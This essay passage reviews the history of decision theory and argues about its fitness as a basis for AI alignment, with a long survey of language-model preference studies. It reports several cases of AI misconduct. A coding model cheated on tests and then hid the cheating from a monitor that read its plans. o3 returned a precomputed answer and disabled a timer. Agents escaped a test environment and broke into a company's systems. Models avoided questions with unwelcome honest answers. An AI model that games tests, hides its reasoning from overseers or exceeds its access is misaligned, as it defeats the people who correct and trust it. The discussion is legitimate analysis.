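A resemblance between two methods is weak evidence that they belong to the same tradition. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records from Breslau to estimate how long people would live. His table lists 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, which implies that a 40-year-old had a 2 per cent chance of dying within the year. For people aged 70, the chance was about 8 per cent, yet the English government was selling lifetime annuities to both at the same price. Halley's method of predicting from past cases resembles machine learning, and Hardt and Recht open their textbook with it, but that does not make him part of a tradition that began with wartime computers. Even with the perceptron, researchers recognised the connection to a gradient formula later, after Rosenblatt had reached the rule another way.

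The link from prediction to AI is also more recent than it looks. According to *How an Electrical Engineer Became an Artificial Intelligence Researcher* (2018), machine learning grew up in computer science departments largely separately from AI. For years "AI" meant programs that reasoned with symbols, and machine learning counted as AI only "if push came to shove". AI adopted many of its current methods late, although the methods themselves have a long continuous history.

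### The weakest join

Randomised trials are the hardest of the four fields to fit into Recht's account. Fisher developed them for farming, in peacetime and without a computer, and later rejected decision theory as a guide to science. The streptomycin and Salk trials were also civilian projects. The Max Planck Institute's list of the fields that made up Cold War rationality includes game theory, operations research and Bayesian decision theory, but not randomised trials. In a sympathetic review, *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*, Rushton admits having been "unsure about the fit" of the chapter on trials until the book's central question linked it to the rest.

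Fisher is linked to Wald and Dantzig through Neyman and Pearson, but what they passed on was the mathematics of testing, which works just as well on data that nobody randomised. The distinctive feature of a trial is the random assignment of treatment, which neither linear programming nor the perceptron needed.

Recht's earlier work points to a different origin. *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* argues that statistics has been the mathematics of bureaucracy from its beginning, and compares random assignment to the lotteries people have used for thousands of years to make fair decisions. Bradford Hill, who advised American health officials on trials, almost never mentioned p-values when writing for doctors and was mainly concerned with keeping bias out of the comparison. This evidence suggests that trials spread because regulators and doctors needed a procedure nobody could rig, and they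 would probably have needed one even if Dantzig had never met von Neumann.

The connection between these fields has since grown stronger. *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (2020) links reinforcement learning to a revival of experimental design in the technology industry. A website that uses Thompson's method to favour whichever page is doing better combines random assignment, prediction and a measure to maximise in one program. The method became common only when companies could run experiments on millions of people without needing doctors to take part.

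## Is the maximising agent a sound basis for AI systems?

Whether or not these fields form one tradition, AI researchers took from them the method of choosing a measure and then training a system to score well on it. A website owner who picks a poor measure can replace it the next week, but the mistake is harder to correct in a system that writes software, advises patients or works for hours without supervision.

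### Objectives that miss the point

In March 2025 OpenAI described a coding model that cheated by ending programs before all the tests had run. The model wrote out its plans before acting, so a second model could read them and report the cheating. OpenAI's researchers then penalised plans that mentioned a cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its plans. Dantzig had a similar problem when he used a computer to choose his diet and it replaced bran with molasses after he limited the bran.

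Explaining the task better may not help, because a model can correctly identify what its user wants and still do something else. In June 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and switched off a step the timer relied on. When METR asked o3 ten times whether conduct of this kind matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

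Stuart Russell, whose textbook had organised AI around the rational agent, came to think that giving a machine a fixed objective was a mistake. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Russell and three colleagues had shown in 2017 that such a machine has a reason to let people stop it.

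Suppose a machine assigns a plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the machine first lets the user approve or stop the plan, and the user always judges correctly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the user is wrong with probability e, it is 6 − 10e, so the machine should still wait as long as e is below 40 per cent. But if the machine assigns the plan a 95 per cent chance of being worth 10, it should wait only if the user is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The safeguard therefore weakens as the machine's confidence rises, even if that confidence is misplaced.

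Learning what people want from what they do also requires a theory of how they make mistakes. In a common one, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If someone picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, tea is ahead by 1 unit of utility. But the same choices fit equally well if β is −1 and coffee is ahead by 1, which would mean the person usually acts against their own wishes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot rule out such absurd readings. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and memory.

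Their more basic objection is that there may be no settled preference to learn. They imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. An indifferent person would move if offered a small payment to do so, but this person may not.

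Suppose a person is choosing whether to stay or move. Staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, while moving scores 2 and 9. If freedom has weight w and security has weight 1 − w, staying is worth 2 + 6w and moving is worth 9 − 7w. A machine that considers every w between 0 and 1 equally likely will value staying at 5 and moving at 5.5, so it will favour moving. It treats w as an unknown fact, but the person may not have decided how much freedom is worth. Philosophers call values *incommensurable* when they cannot be ranked on a common scale.

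People's values also change. Someone may take up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or lower their expectations because they live under oppression. A machine that serves people's current preferences may change what they want later. If it instead serves their future preferences, it has an incentive to make them easier to please. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

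Russell's proposal partly survives this criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually trade one value against another. They also think a good assistant should be uncertain about what its user wants. The o3 case raises a different difficulty, because the model could state the user's intention but its training had not made it act on that intention. Russell's design assumes that developers can give a machine the aim of satisfying people.

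Some changes to how developers collect preferences would help. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people who hold several strong priorities at once. Forcing such people to choose between two options can distort their answers. Letting them say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Other developers have a language model make the comparisons, based on a person's description of what they want. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether the resulting judgements are consistent with each other, and points out that consistency would not prove that they match what the person wants.

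### Can machines do only what people can measure?

Recht argues that without clearly defined actions, outcomes and metrics, "we can't mechanize problem solving". Henry Farrell, the political scientist who writes Programmable Mutter, applies this to claims that AI is overtaking people. A benchmark needs a clear goal and good data, which also make a task easy to automate. So benchmarks favour machines, much as the rules of Meehl's contest favoured formulas in Recht's account.

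The mathematical results of 2026 fit this argument. OpenAI's system disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a precisely stated problem whose answer the proof checker Lean could verify. Farrell argues that machine learning is useful for problems that are too messy for ordinary code but not too messy to predict. Mathematical research falls within this range because checking a proof is mechanical but finding one is not.

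OpenAI's benchmark GDPval is a harder test because its tasks are open-ended. It has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a financial analysis. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model won or tied 48 per cent of the comparisons, and by December a newer one had reached 71 per cent. The graders only had to recognise the better of two pieces of work, without a formula for what makes a legal document good, as graders do when developers train a reward model.

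Recht's condition is therefore too strict if it requires an explicit formula. A defender of the condition can answer that, in GDPval, someone had already divided the job into tasks, gathered the files and specified the product. GDPval does not test whether a lawyer would notice that the client needs no document.

Measures based on judgement are also less dependable than a proof checker. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, which a panel of three other models compared in pairs. The panel rated the work more highly when the models had been told that doing well was important, with a win rate of 77 per cent excluding ties. The failure reports written under this instruction proposed more concrete remedies, but they were also 66 words longer on average, and the panel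 tended to favour longer reports. A developer who trained a model on such a panel's judgements could therefore get better reports or padded ones.

Farrell concedes that nobody can tell in advance which problems machine learning will solve. That makes the claim hard to refute, because people can always find a metric in a task after a machine has learned to do it. Recht himself gives good driving as an example of an unclear outcome, yet engineers have made self-driving cars much more practical by working through one difficulty after another.

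The argument is stronger when people disagree about ends. In one of Farrell's examples, a city can spend its money on a playground or a fire station. Suppose plan A serves 900 families and protects 100 businesses, plan B serves 500 and protects 400, and plan C serves 400 and protects 300. A program can discard C because B is better on both counts, just as Wald discarded inadmissible rules. To choose between A and B, someone has to decide how many families count for as much as one business, and parents and shopkeepers may never agree. Farrell also quotes Herbert Simon as saying that residents may value taking part in planning their city, which a score for the finished city would leave out.

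### The argument from exploitation

People working on AI safety have long discussed an argument that sufficiently capable agents will come to maximise expected utility, whatever their designers intended. Its premises are that an agent whose choices do not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a plan that is worse than another it could have followed, that others can then exploit it, and that sufficiently capable agents will avoid such losses.

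Writers often credit this conclusion to "coherence theorems". Thornley (2023) argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, proved that anyone who satisfies certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, but not that anyone who breaks an axiom will be worse off for it. That further claim rests on money-pump arguments, which need additional assumptions about how the agent chooses that may be false.

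The weakest point is *completeness*, the part of the ordering axiom that rules out options an agent cannot compare. Suppose an agent owns a flat in Paris with a parking space. It prefers this to the same flat without parking, but cannot rank either against a house in Lima. A trader offers the house in exchange for the flat with parking, then offers the flat without parking in exchange for the house. If the agent accepts both offers, it loses the parking space and gets nothing in return. It can protect itself by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule blocks the second trade without requiring the agent to rank the house against either flat.

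*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the fullest defence of completeness. The defence relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, so what an agent once owned, such as a parking space, should make no difference. Whether or not this principle binds people, an engineer can build a machine whose choices also depend on what it has given up.

A stronger reply doesn't need a trader. Suppose an agent values safety and speed, has no rate of exchange between them, and refuses any change that makes either worse. It will get one of two equally likely offers. One adds 3 units of safety and removes 1 of speed, and the other adds 3 of speed and removes 1 of safety. The agent refuses whichever offer it gets and gains nothing. If it had planned to accept either, it would have gained an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit of each, so its policy of refusing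 leaves it worse off on average in both safety and speed. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued along these lines in 2023.

A plan that avoids this criticism scores best for some fixed weights on safety and speed. But the argument does not determine which weights the agent will use, just as Wald's theorem does not determine the prior. It also assumes that the agent chooses one plan for every offer it might ever receive. Savage called this "look before you leap" and thought it ridiculous when taken to its extreme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent could feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms.

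Even if capable agents maximise expected utility, that alone predicts little about their behaviour. For example, a machine that never moves maximises a utility function that ranks staying still highest. Researchers have derived worrying tendencies, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off, for wide ranges of utility functions, but only by adding assumptions about what the agent values and knows.

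If an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences, designers can use those gaps. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 9 for an easy request and 5 for a hard one. If it maximises its total reward, it has a reason to talk its user into easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on work by Thornley, propose an assistant that ranks ways of handling each request but has no preference between one series of requests and another. This assistant would still do the hard job as well as it could, without trying to avoid it. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

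### Do current models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each model saw two at a time and had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options and combined the answers, because models sometimes favour one position. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit

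P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the larger models' answers better. The largest models' answers formed a cycle in less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for answers chosen by tossing a coin. When free to answer in their own words, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility in more than 60 per cent of questions.

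Some of the fitted values were disturbing. They implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The ten-to-one ratio comes from fitting the utility of N lives in each country to a ln N + b, then finding the numbers of lives with equal utility. This step can turn a modest difference in utility into a large ratio. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 in b gives a ratio of ten to one, but if a is 2, the same gap gives only about three to one.

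Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, which required a preference, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

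The two findings are compatible. A model may treat lives as equal when a neutral answer is allowed, yet consistently favour the same side when it has to choose. A utility function fitted to those choices can show a large gap, for the same reason that a reward model exaggerates a slight preference that every rater shares. The neutral answer might also be a polite response learned in training. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so they did not test the ten-to-one figure directly.

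In other experiments, they put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These small changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several newer studies in which models' choices changed with the order of the options or the character a model was playing.

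Part of the explanation may lie in how a model picks an answer. When it must reply with a single token, it gives each option a score z and chooses that option with a probability proportional to e^z. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to infer people's utilities from their choices, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Any single question therefore yields a set of utilities automatically, and the test is whether they stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Buchanan and Foster found that models that were coherent about the economic content of a choice did not necessarily pass this test.

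In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and start work on them. When offered a short and a long version of the same task, the models were usually more inclined to choose the short one for alphabetical sorting than for inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of this effect implies that, other things being equal, a model would pick a different question about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers intended either pattern.

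More capable models again produced fewer cycles. But some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, which creates cycles by itself. When those models were excluded, the trend was weaker for ordinary questions and no longer clear for professional tasks.

A consistent ranking need not motivate a model to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay or report won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51 per cent of comparisons with work done for one it ranked low, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, because stressing the importance of the competition had improved their work. Their work got worse when the same kind of promise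 was attached to a harmful cause, which is some evidence that they treated the promises as real.

Medical decisions show a similar gap between what models report and what they do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* inferred four models' losses from their diagnoses and also asked each model what losses it was using. The table shows how often the models' decisions minimised expected loss.

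| Model | Using the losses it reported | Using the inferred losses | Using inferred losses, after it saw its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The inferred losses have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the model's decisions. Even so, a hospital that asked GPT-5 how it weighed a missed illness against a false alarm would have got a poor description of the model's behaviour. Including the probability in the question made the models more consistent but also changed the losses their decisions implied. When the researchers specified the losses to use, most models moved in the right direction, though some went too far and others moved the wrong way.

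These experiments suggest that a utility function can summarise a capable model's answers to one kind of question, but nobody has shown that the same function governs its work on other tasks. A model can also do harm without a utility function. Page mentions OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent could do that in pursuit of a single assigned task, however it would answer the experiments' questions.

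### What the alternatives still optimise

Developers can write principles instead of relying only on raters' choices. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles, revises them and learns from the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and training raises the score derived from these judgements. People can read and dispute the principles, which they cannot do with a reward model's weights. But the system still maximises a score that depends on how the judging model applies the principles.

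No list of principles can cover every case, and principles can conflict, for instance when an honest answer would upset someone. A judge that is given only finished answers will not detect a model that avoids such questions, as the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment did.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to agree on standards for its particular role. They oppose adding up everyone's preferences, although John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner must do so if the planner and every individual maximise expected utility and the planner prefers whatever everyone prefers. Adding preferences up also requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does not provide.

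Suppose, though, that three groups could score three policies on a common scale.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | −12 | 8 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Z | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Policy X has the highest total but badly harms the third group. If each group can veto a policy that harms it, X is ruled out, but someone still has to choose between Y and Z. Z has the higher total, but a rule that protects the worst-off group would select Y. Negotiation can settle which rule to use, and a developer must then train the system to follow it.

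Developers may also be tempted to simulate the negotiation. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias. The assembly's members were profiles drawn from US census data, and a language model supplied their preferences, so no actual citizen had a chance to object to the result.

A third option is to let the system inform a decision without making it. In *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, the machine-learning researcher Cho approvingly quotes a line from Recht's book: "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose". Under this approach, software for the doctor in the first example would report the probability of illness and leave the doctor and patient to weigh the possible losses. Its designers would still choose which treatments to list and train the software to minimise prediction error.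 Cho warns that people in this field often pick an inaccurate stand-in for what they want and then declare it the perfect objective.

A good prediction may also be useless to the person who receives it. In an interview (Hendrix 2026, *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*), the researcher Ben Green describes helping to build a system for the city of Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment. The website soon stopped working because the city had no staff to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to repair or demolish the properties, a problem that measuring the model's accuracy would not have revealed.
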